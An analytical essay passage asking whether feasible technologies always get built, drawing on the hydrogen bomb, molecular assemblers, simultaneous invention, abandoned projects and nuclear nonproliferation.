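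Iraq still did not get a bomb. It had spent perhaps $5–10 billion and employed about 27,000 people, but only a few of the planned separators were running when the war began. Davis and Kay estimated that it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material, though they did not know whether its engineers could have made the whole plant work. Iraq had found another route after Israel's attack blocked one, but the war and the inspections then closed them all. Its programme is good evidence that a determined government will look for another route, but weaker evidence that the new route will succeed.

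### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a better example of engineers succeeding after a design failed. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a weapon in which an atomic bomb would ignite heavy hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October, and all eight members who attended opposed the effort.

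Some of their reasons were technical. The design probably needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors would have to produce. Theory alone could not show whether a given design would work, so it would have to be built and detonated, perhaps many times. The committee declined to give odds for any particular design, but it thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The advisers were thus more confident that the weapon could be built than that any design they could describe would work.

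Their other reasons were moral. Heavy hydrogen is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so they saw no limit to the bomb's power except the difficulty of delivering it. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that American work would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation if it did. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. None of the eight was a pacifist, and the same report asked for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

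In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told the president that they could not settle the question themselves. It was a bad time to argue for restraint. The physicist Herbert York recalls in his history, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia the year before and that the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue.

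Calculations then showed that the design was unlikely to work. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that it would need far more tritium than its supporters had expected. Ulam and Fermi found that even if the hydrogen caught fire, it would probably not keep burning. Early in 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller thought of a different arrangement that avoided these problems. The United States tested a device based on it on 1 November 1952, almost exactly three years after the committee's report. The device exploded with a force of about ten million tons of TNT.

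Oppenheimer had stopped resisting by then. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, he called the 1949 design "a tortured thing" and said the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that." All that remained, he said, was the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon once they had it. This is odd, because a bomb that might be a weapon of genocide is no less so when its design is elegant. In 1949 he may have relied on the technical doubts more than he realised. But at the hearing he was also defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to emphasise how readily he had come round.

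The case supports the third premise well. A design that some of the best physicists in the world had worked on for years turned out to be hopeless, and within about a year they had another. But they had advantages that most engineers lack. The president had ordered them to keep looking before anyone had the new idea, and the United States already had atomic bombs, which all hydrogen bombs so far have needed to start the reaction. A country without the enriched uranium or plutonium to make an atomic bomb could not have used Teller and Ulam's idea even if it had known about it.

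### Perpetual motion and the weather

Sometimes engineering finds no other route. Inventors have tried to achieve perpetual motion with unbalanced wheels, magnets, floats and siphons. In terms of the model, all these designs need energy from nowhere, an input that has no chance of being available. The Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine such machines. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until decades later, but the Academy's members had seen enough failures to suspect a common cause.

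No known law of physics forbids the weather control that von Neumann expected. American researchers discovered in 1946 that dry ice, and later silver iodide, could make some clouds release their moisture. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to try to wash out North Vietnamese supply roads, but Sandberg describes the technology as limited and unreliable. Government scientists also seeded hurricanes between 1962 and 1983, but they could not distinguish any weakening they caused from natural changes in the storms.

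A storm involves far more energy than any fleet of aircraft can supply, so seeding can only set off a change that was already close to happening. The weather is also so hard to predict that nobody can say with much confidence what seeding will do, or afterwards what it did. An army that wants rain on a particular road on a particular day has to overcome both problems, whatever substance it sprays.

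In 1977 governments agreed on the Environmental Modification Convention, which bans hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Sandberg lists it among the more successful restrictions on technology, but it may have little to do with the absence of weather weapons. The treaty permits peaceful weather modification, and China and other countries have spent heavily on rainmaking since then. If lawful civilian work hasn't produced reliable control of storms, the main obstacle is probably physical rather than legal. Sandberg also observes that bans can work when few people want the technology, and few generals want a weapon as unreliable as rainmaking.

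### Drexler against Smalley

Molecular assemblers are the most disputed example. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced them to the public in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). An assembler would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely, and some assemblers could copy themselves. Drexler expected such machines to bring enormous benefits, but warned that those that copied themselves could threaten life on Earth. He considered their development inevitable. Bill Joy's fears about nanotechnology were largely about these machines.

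Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler would have to hold every atom in a reaction to control it, and that its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. He thought the fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who quote Smalley in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reply that these are objections to building things by positioning molecules and have nothing to do with self-replication.

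Drexler and Smalley debated this in four letters, published with an introduction by Baum (2003) as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler first accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, saying he had never proposed fingers that hold single atoms. His assemblers would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction and so don't need to be held. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, do precise chemistry without such fingers.

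Smalley was glad to hear that fingers wouldn't work, and said the same argument ruled out using fingers on larger pieces. He then asked what would replace them. Something like an enzyme would need water, he argued, and a machine that worked in water could not make silicon, steel, copper or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler wanted enzyme-like chemistry without water, he was relying on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries." Smalley also asked how the machine would detect and correct its errors.

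Drexler answered that he had a factory in mind, with no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots. Computer-controlled conveyors and mechanical arms would carry molecules to the right place and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and precise positioning would add to what they could do. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose other molecules or another target. He proposed working in stages, first using self-assembling molecules to build simple machines, then using those machines to build better ones. He also made a version of the "if we don't, somebody worse will" argument, writing that failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

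In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. The atoms, he argued, have to follow one particular path among a huge number. He doubted that a mechanical arm could ever reliably produce more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. Anything better, he thought, would need an enzyme-like tool in a liquid. He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work, and accused him of frightening children.

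Smalley's argument about water was weak, because chemists had been running enzymes in other liquids since the 1980s. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had yet to hear of a scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water, though he knew of some who shared Smalley's conclusion. The lack of a working plan for assemblers also didn't show that they were impossible, since nobody had a working plan for atomic energy in 1933 either.

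His doubt about the short list was a much better objection, because only experiments could answer it. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, judged in 2004 that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's proposals. Even if so, a design can go unrefuted for years without anyone knowing how to build it.

### Where atom-by-atom building stands

Researchers can now do some of what Smalley doubted, on a tiny scale. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon chip. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to commercialise this kind of manufacturing. They stand molecules upright on a surface, each holding a carbon pair, and bring the chip towards one of them. The pair bonds to the chip at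 a spot where they have removed two hydrogen atoms. When they pull the chip away, the pair breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip. This happens in a vacuum at about −269°C, without water or enzymes.

The largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms, arranged in an X. The researchers also built a structure of eight carbon atoms in four steps, which succeeded in 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without a mistake. Larger structures would need more steps, and even if each step succeeded 97 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through 100 without an error would be about 5 per cent, and through 1,000 practically zero. A useful machine would contain far more atoms than that. Drexler had predicted a million operations a second, whereas Cowie and colleagues move the chip in tiny steps and take a new image after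 each one.

The company's second paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), supports one of Drexler's replies. On bare silicon, the same kind of molecule left its carbon behind only about 54 per cent of the time, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. To make a tool that would always remove silicon, the researchers replaced a germanium atom at the molecule's centre with carbon and shortened its legs. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to take out about ten atoms in an L shape. They could also pick up stray silicon atoms, a first step towards the error correction that Smalley had asked about. The list of reliable reactions is still short and applies to one kind of surface.

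Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both papers, so the project's hopes come partly from people who defended assemblers twenty years ago. An independent group at the University of Nottingham gives a more sober account in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026). When they tried to set down copper atoms one after another, an unwanted clump usually formed sooner or later, though other groups have had more consistent results. One impressive method, which swaps silicon and tin atoms, depends on a lucky combination of the two elements and does not transfer easily to other materials. The Nottingham group did find a small case where one route worked after another had failed. Pushing a third copper atom sideways towards a pair always produced a line, but lowering it from above produced a compact triangle.

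Other researchers have used an electron beam to move tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes, at room temperature (MIT News, 2026). This is far faster, but it is not the same as building any molecule one likes. The self-assembly that Drexler suggested as a first stage has also advanced. Researchers can fold DNA into many shapes and simple moving devices, although *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) lists stability, scale and manufacturing among the remaining barriers.

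Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general assembler. The ribosomes in every living cell show that molecular machines can build other molecular machines, so no known law rules out the whole idea. All the routes may share some obstacle, such as the need to make millions of reactions work without an uncorrected error. Or few people may have tried. Drexler complained in 2003 that a mistaken belief in impossibility had held back American research. The evidence so far doesn't settle which explanation is right.

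### The routes people remember

Engineers who get round an obstacle are more likely to become famous than those who give up, which makes the third premise look stronger than it is. Far more people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, the subject of many books, than of the attempts to weaken hurricanes. Suppose the first route fails for 100 goals, and engineers reach 30 of them another way and drop the other 70. A historian looking back might find 27 of the successes but only 7 of the dropped goals. In that sample, engineers found another route 79 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

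After people abandon a project, they also tend to remember it as never having been feasible, so it no longer seems to count against the premise that engineering always finds another route. If we count only the goals that somebody eventually reached, the premise can't be wrong.

Treating every abandoned goal as proof that no other route existed would be the opposite mistake. Engineers may have run out of money or interest with a good route still untried, as the Americans did with the centrifuge. Some goals also take a very long time. Sandberg points out that Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before anyone built a helicopter, and an observer in 1800 would have counted the idea as a failure.

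A fairer test would start with goals that people announced before anyone knew the outcome. In 1923 J. B. S. Haldane predicted genetic engineering to improve human health, and doctors now use gene therapy. Von Neumann's forecasts of weather control and almost free energy have not come true. Two forecasters are too few to give a success rate, but their lists at least include the failures.

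## Does everything that can be built get built?

Even when physics allows a technology and engineers know how to build it, somebody still has to want it, pay for it and complete it. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the automation company Mechanize, argue from history that somebody nearly always will.

Technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Some writers think people discover this "tech tree" rather than design it, because inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 the US patent office received Alexander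 Graham Bell's application for the telephone as its fifth filing of the day, and Elisha Gray's notice of an almost identical design as its thirty-ninth.

Their other evidence comes from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids around central plazas, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

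Barnett and colleagues claim that bans fail against technologies with large and immediate advantages. They note that Catholic monarchies could not control the printing press, smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s.

In all these cases, a government was trying to stop an existing technology from spreading. Smugglers, for example, carried abroad designs that people in Britain had already drawn. These cases are good evidence that a working technology is hard to contain, but weak evidence about whether people can choose not to build a technology. Containment can also last a long time, as when China kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries even though silk was very valuable.

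### Counting simultaneous inventions

The argument from simultaneous invention is more than a century old. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) drew on a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

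The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that people make independently more than once. He held that multiples are in principle the normal pattern, so a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. He also noted that, since the early nineteenth century, scholars had been independently discovering that multiples exist.

Merton attached a condition to this claim. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Anyone who wants to hold a technology back is trying to remove that attention. If most investigators stay away, Merton's claim no longer predicts a discovery.

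We also can't use lists of multiples to estimate how common they are, because the people who compiled them were looking for multiples. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that try to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project, and Clancy uses this to estimate a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a confidential database before they publish, so researchers could check for overlapping work, and they found independent discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins. The lowest figure comes from American patents. Until 2013 the patent office had to rule on who came first when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it did so for only about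 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

Famous inventions have a much higher rate of multiple invention. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases more than one person had described the idea in workable form or tried to build it, and in 72 cases more than one had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel, for example. The 72 cases are better evidence, because the 105 include an early transistor patent whose author almost certainly could not have built the device. Potter suspects that his rate is higher than Clancy's because important problems attract more inventors. That seems right, and it helps the inevitability argument, whose supporters care about powerful technologies rather than the average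 research paper.

### The discoveries nobody makes

These counts cover only discoveries that somebody made. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simple model that also includes the ones nobody made. In it, a thousand blindfolded pickers each reach for one apple at random on a tree that holds a thousand. Some apples are picked by several hands, some by one, and many by none.

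Suppose that in some period an average of λ people independently hit on each possible discovery. The chance that exactly k people make a particular one is then

e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). With one person per discovery on average, nobody makes 37 per cent of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37 per cent, and two or more people make the remaining 26 per cent.

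| Average number of discoverers (λ) | Nobody finds it | One person does | Two or more do | Multiples among the discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

If λ were 1, everyone would miss more than a third of possible discoveries, and a historian would have no record of them. She would see that 42 per cent of known discoveries were multiples, and might well conclude that discovery was inevitable. Potter's 72 cases are 38 per cent of his list, which fits a λ of about 0.9. At that rate, people would have missed about 41 per cent of comparable inventions in the period. Clancy's 2.5 per cent fits a λ of 0.05, with 95 per cent missed.

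Those percentages are not measurements, since they come from a model that treats all discoveries as equally easy and equally attractive. Without that assumption, multiples are even weaker evidence of inevitability. Suppose half of all possible discoveries attract two people each on average and the other half attract nobody. The overall average is still one, but 69 per cent of the discoveries made are multiples, and people miss 57 per cent of all possible discoveries. Both figures are higher than before, so the share of multiples can rise even when people miss more discoveries.

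The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the same kind of evidence to argue that inventions are inevitable. Kelly (2010) cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with similar ones to get 1,546 cases. According to Kelly, the cases fit the pattern expected if inventors were interchangeable and almost random. But the blindfolded pickers in Price's model are also interchangeable and random, and they leave many apples on the tree. Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that only rerunning history could prove that the same inventions would appear in roughly the same order.

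The model supports the inevitability argument more strongly over longer periods, because new researchers keep arriving who might take up an idea. Clancy supposes that after one researcher drops an idea, somebody else has a 2–3 per cent chance of publishing it in any given year. The chance that it remains unpublished after 20 years is then between 54 and 67 per cent. If the rate stayed at 2.5 per cent, that chance would fall to about 8 per cent after a century and below 1 per cent after two. On these assumptions, a missed idea is usually published eventually, though after a long delay.

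The rate need not stay constant, though. As Clancy points out, an overlooked idea may become easier to find as knowledge builds up around it, or researchers may move on and never return to the area. Scientists who lose contact tend to work on increasingly different topics. After the First World War broke out, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics diverged a little more each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on similar problems.

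Unlike a neglected idea, a weapon that everybody recognises as decisive may attract many teams at once. If an average of five teams succeed per period, the chance that none succeeds in a given period is under 1 per cent. If governments persuaded nine teams in ten to stop, the average would fall to 0.5 and that chance would rise to 61 per cent. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that no individual inventor is indispensable, but it doesn't show that a technology would arrive on time if most of the people capable of building it refused.

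### Two hemispheres

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that civilisations developed independently of one another. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago (2025) points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have suitable roads, such as the Maya's raised limestone causeways, one of which was more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain the absence of carts by the lack of animals to pull them, but Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal.

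Perhaps the Aztecs would have built carts eventually, but Barnett and colleagues mostly claim something stronger, that technologies appear soon after they become possible and in roughly the same order everywhere. Drago's other examples are weaker. The Romans made very durable concrete, and the ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator that nobody matched for more than a thousand years. People lost these skills after developing them, so the examples are evidence that progress can go backwards, not that people leave possible things unbuilt.

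The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards also has a selection problem. Anyone looking for similarities between two large societies will find plenty, and anyone looking for differences could list just as many, starting with ocean-going ships and iron tools. A proper test would choose the technologies first and then check which societies had them. Even then there would be little evidence, because so few large civilisations grew up in real isolation.

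Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks that people who believe in a single path of progress tend to dismiss the societies that don't fit. He observes in *No True Scotland* that if civilisations are defined as societies with certain technologies, then it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on those technologies. The North American city of Cahokia, for instance, was the centre of a complex and dominant society that had no writing.

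Maas also considers the economic historian Robert Heilbroner's view that technical change was more accidental before market competition guided it and more predictable afterward. Maas doubts that the break was so sharp. If Heilbroner is right, we can learn little about what modern companies will do from either the Aztecs' lack of carts or their street grids.

### Being forced through the door

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers one explanation of why choices might make little difference in the end, which he called military–economic adaptationism in a 2015 article. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that technology opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others come under pressure to adopt it too, and those that refuse may lose their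 resources or their independence.

The mechanism can work even when nobody likes the technology and societies have a great deal of free choice, because societies whose choices make them less competitive shrink or get conquered. Milner and Solstad make a related argument in *Technological Change and the International System* that state leaders are more willing to adopt policies that speed up new technology when they fear attack or coercion by other countries.

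Dafoe argues that those who emphasise human choice and those who emphasise technological pressure can both be right, depending mainly on the scale being considered. A single firm or city may have a lot of choice over a decade, while competition may leave whole societies with very little over several centuries.

The advantage must also be large enough to matter before circumstances change. If two countries start out equal and one grows at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 2, the first will be about 2.6 times as large after a century. If a technology adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, the gap after a century is about 10 per cent, which a better government or a good harvest could easily offset. The advantage must also go to those who adopt the technology. A weapon that destroys its owner along with everyone else gives no lasting advantage, though rulers may still build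 it if they misjudge the danger or want it as a threat.

Dafoe's mechanism also requires rivals. Maas counts a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan as a case of restraint. The Tokugawa shoguns governed a unified country that faced little danger from abroad for most of that time, and Japan rearmed rapidly after Western warships arrived in the 1850s. Dafoe's mechanism accounts for both the restraint and its end. A single world government, or a firm agreement among all the leading powers, would similarly remove much of the competitive pressure.

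The mechanism also begins only after somebody has built the technology. It explains the spread of gunpowder much better than its invention, and Milner and Solstad note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. States do sometimes build a weapon because they fear that a rival will, as the United States did with the hydrogen bomb. But that fear depends on beliefs about the rival. Those beliefs can be wrong, and inspections or treaties can change them.

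### What people left unbuilt

The opposite evidence comes from technologies that arrived very late or never. Maas lists several in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). People had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device for passing thread across a loom, in 1733. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanical sawmills, because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, says that the science behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining its parts.

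These delays are a problem for the claim that things get invented soon after they become possible. Someone could have made a flying shuttle in ancient Egypt, and cloth was valuable enough to reward the inventor. But people did eventually invent the shuttle and the maser, so neither counts against the claim that whatever can be built gets built in the long run.

Maas's other cases are projects that people considered and dropped. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb of 10 gigatons, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The United States abandoned a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit as a reflector for military radio. The full survey lists about 160 candidate cases, and Maas says many need much further analysis.

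He thinks the true number may be even larger. The survey includes only cases with public records, and a weapon proposed in a secret memo and rejected a week later leaves almost no trace. Even very large things can disappear from history. In the second century, the Kushan Empire built a wooden tower near modern Peshawar that was perhaps 400 to 700 feet high. Lightning repeatedly burned it down, and it is far less famous than smaller stone buildings.

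There is a bias in the other direction too. Proposals take little effort, and inventors and generals have made thousands that had no prospect of success. A researcher who searches the archives for abandoned technologies will find a great many, just as Ogburn and Thomas found many inventions made independently by more than one person when they looked for them.

### Did they work, and would they have paid?

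One objection to Maas's list is that people dropped most of these projects because they didn't work, cost too much or did only what other technologies already did, rather than out of moral restraint. If so, the list doesn't refute the inevitability argument, which is about feasible technologies that somebody has good reason to want.

The objection is clearly right about some cases. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era, but rainmaking was so unreliable that armies gave up little. Communications satellites soon did the job of the copper needles. The Soviet Union didn't build an internet, but other countries did. In the last two cases people got the capability anyway, through another device or in another country, as Bostrom's completion conjecture predicts. Many of the other cases also involve only one or two countries, so they are evidence that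 a government can hold itself back, but not that the whole world went without the technology.

Some cases, such as the electric car, are harder to classify. Electric cars were about as common as petrol cars in the United States in the early 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to culture, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The more obvious explanation is that batteries stored too little energy for long journeys. Yet batteries might have improved sooner if more people had bought electric cars and more companies had invested in them. Whether a technology is profitable depends partly on how much people have already invested in it, so a lack of profit is sometimes the result of earlier choices.

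Maas replies that the reasons varied. Some projects did look unworkable or redundant, and others ended because of bureaucratic infighting or political instability. People seem to have stopped because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure in only a few of the 160 cases surveyed.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* offers a better answer to the objection. Its example is geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate, which could feasibly bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. With benefits roughly a thousand times the cost, it would clearly be worthwhile for the world as a whole. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with its rivals. Despite the technology's value, no country would have a competitive reason to go first, so Dafoe's mechanism gives no reason to expect geoengineering.

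Even if stricter research ruled out three-quarters of Maas's cases, forty would remain, enough to refute the claim that people build everything they can. We still would not know how often restraint works, because nobody has a comparable count of the dangerous and profitable technologies that people built.

### Which replies to Mechanize succeed?

Drago's strongest point is that Barnett and colleagues start with a claim about all technologies and retreat to one about those that give a decisive advantage. The wheel, the sawmill and the flying shuttle are evidence against the broad claim but count little against the narrow one, since none of them offered the prospect of overwhelming a rival at once.

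He also objects that the position can't be tested, because its defenders can say afterward that anything people didn't build must not have been decisive. They do treat some examples this way, but the narrower claim can be tested if someone judges the advantage beforehand. A historian could look for technologies that well-informed people at the time thought feasible and decisive, then count how many were never built.

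Drago also argues, less convincingly, that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who predicted revolution and also campaigned for it. But people can consistently try to hasten something they think would happen anyway. Barnett and colleagues say openly that the only real options are to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. Their company's interest in the conclusion is a good reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

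*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply, largely agrees that technology shapes society but attacks the comparison of humanity to a stream. Water runs downhill, but much of it sits in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The comparison can't settle the matter, since water provides examples for both sides. The essay's historical example is more useful. It argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but that Canada became independent slowly and peacefully while hundreds of thousands of people died in the partition of India. Even someone who is sure of an outcome therefore has reason to care how it comes about.

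Other critics say that the Mechanize essay treats humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. Countries that learned to monitor and trust one another could refuse technologies they now feel compelled to build. This objection answers the argument that competition among rivals makes restraint impossible, but predicting that countries will learn in time is at least as speculative as predicting that they won't. Some critics also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but the missiles already existed, so his decision has little to do with whether people can avoid building dangerous technologies.

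*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) examines the word "inevitable", which covers the whole future. Over a long enough time almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Arguing that we may as well build a technology now because it will come eventually is like arguing that we may as well die today because we will die some day. Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within n years. An idea with a 2.5 per cent chance of rediscovery each year is nowhere near 20-inevitable, but it is close to 200-inevitable if the rate holds. People who call a technology inevitable rarely say what period they mean, and only the shorter period is much use to a government deciding what to do this decade.

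Borretti also argues that economic value can't make a technology inevitable, because rich societies have already given up valuable things. His main example is nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues can reply that coal and gas also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons are a better test of their narrower claim, because these weapons have no close substitute and governments knew after 1945 that they worked. Yet by Maas's count, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb.

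## Have states given up weapons they could build?

Restraint is hardest with weapons, because a state that forgoes a weapon its rivals build may lose a war. If Barnett and colleagues are right that prevention fails against technologies that give quick, overwhelming military advantages, we would expect no government to have given up a decisive weapon it could build.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless the talks succeeded, the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

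Six countries had nuclear weapons by 1970, counting Israel, which had secretly built a bomb in 1967. India's test in 1974 made seven. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, so his warning was not simply a prediction. But the CIA was just as pessimistic later. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, it judged after India's test that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

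In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (a second summary of the paper says sixteen), and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that explored a programme never got the bomb, but most of those that launched one did. Much of the restraint came early, before governments had committed money and reputations. The count leaves out countries such as Canada, which worked on the wartime bomb project but never tried to build a bomb of its own.

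Some of the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programs would have struggled to build a bomb. Libya bought equipment abroad and was still far from a bomb when it gave up in 2003. But Sweden had uranium, reactors and an advanced arms industry, and it studied nuclear weapons for about twenty years before renouncing them in 1968.

South Africa is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It built six bombs while it was isolated over apartheid and feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and it decided in 1989 to dismantle them. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the government wanted to end its isolation. Some historians suspect it also didn't want a future black government to inherit the bombs.

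Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so they gave up less than it seems. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, which any government now asked to trade weapons for promises will remember.

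The claim that the bomb was inevitable requires only that one state would build it, so these cases don't show that anyone could have prevented it. They are evidence against the idea that competition forces every capable state to follow the first. Restraint also affects safety, because the risk of nuclear use grows with the number of states that have the weapons. Suppose each nuclear-armed state has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of using a weapon, by choice or by mistake. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one state does so within 50 years is 36 per cent with nine states and 71 per cent with 25.

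### Why did most states stop?

One explanation is that powerful allies protected the states that went without nuclear weapons. After India's test, the United States renewed its security guarantees to its non-nuclear allies in Europe and Asia, while the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. In the 1970s South Korea, which depended on American troops, ended a secret weapons programme under American pressure. But Britain and France built bombs despite their alliance with the United States, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland dropped their plans without any formal guarantee. Guarantees also work only while people believe them. In recent polls, about 70 per cent of South Koreans said they wanted their country to have its own bomb.

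Trying to get the bomb is also dangerous. In a cross-national analysis, Robison found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, then drops sharply once it has them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. This danger discourages governments from starting a weapons program, but it gives a government close to finishing one a strong reason to hurry.

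Supplier countries also made bombs harder to build. Every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and in 1974 these countries drew up a list of nuclear goods that they would export only under international inspection. Sandberg notes that the general "nuclear secrets" got out, but that the engineering was difficult enough for controls on materials and key components to work. He thinks political pressure did more than the law.

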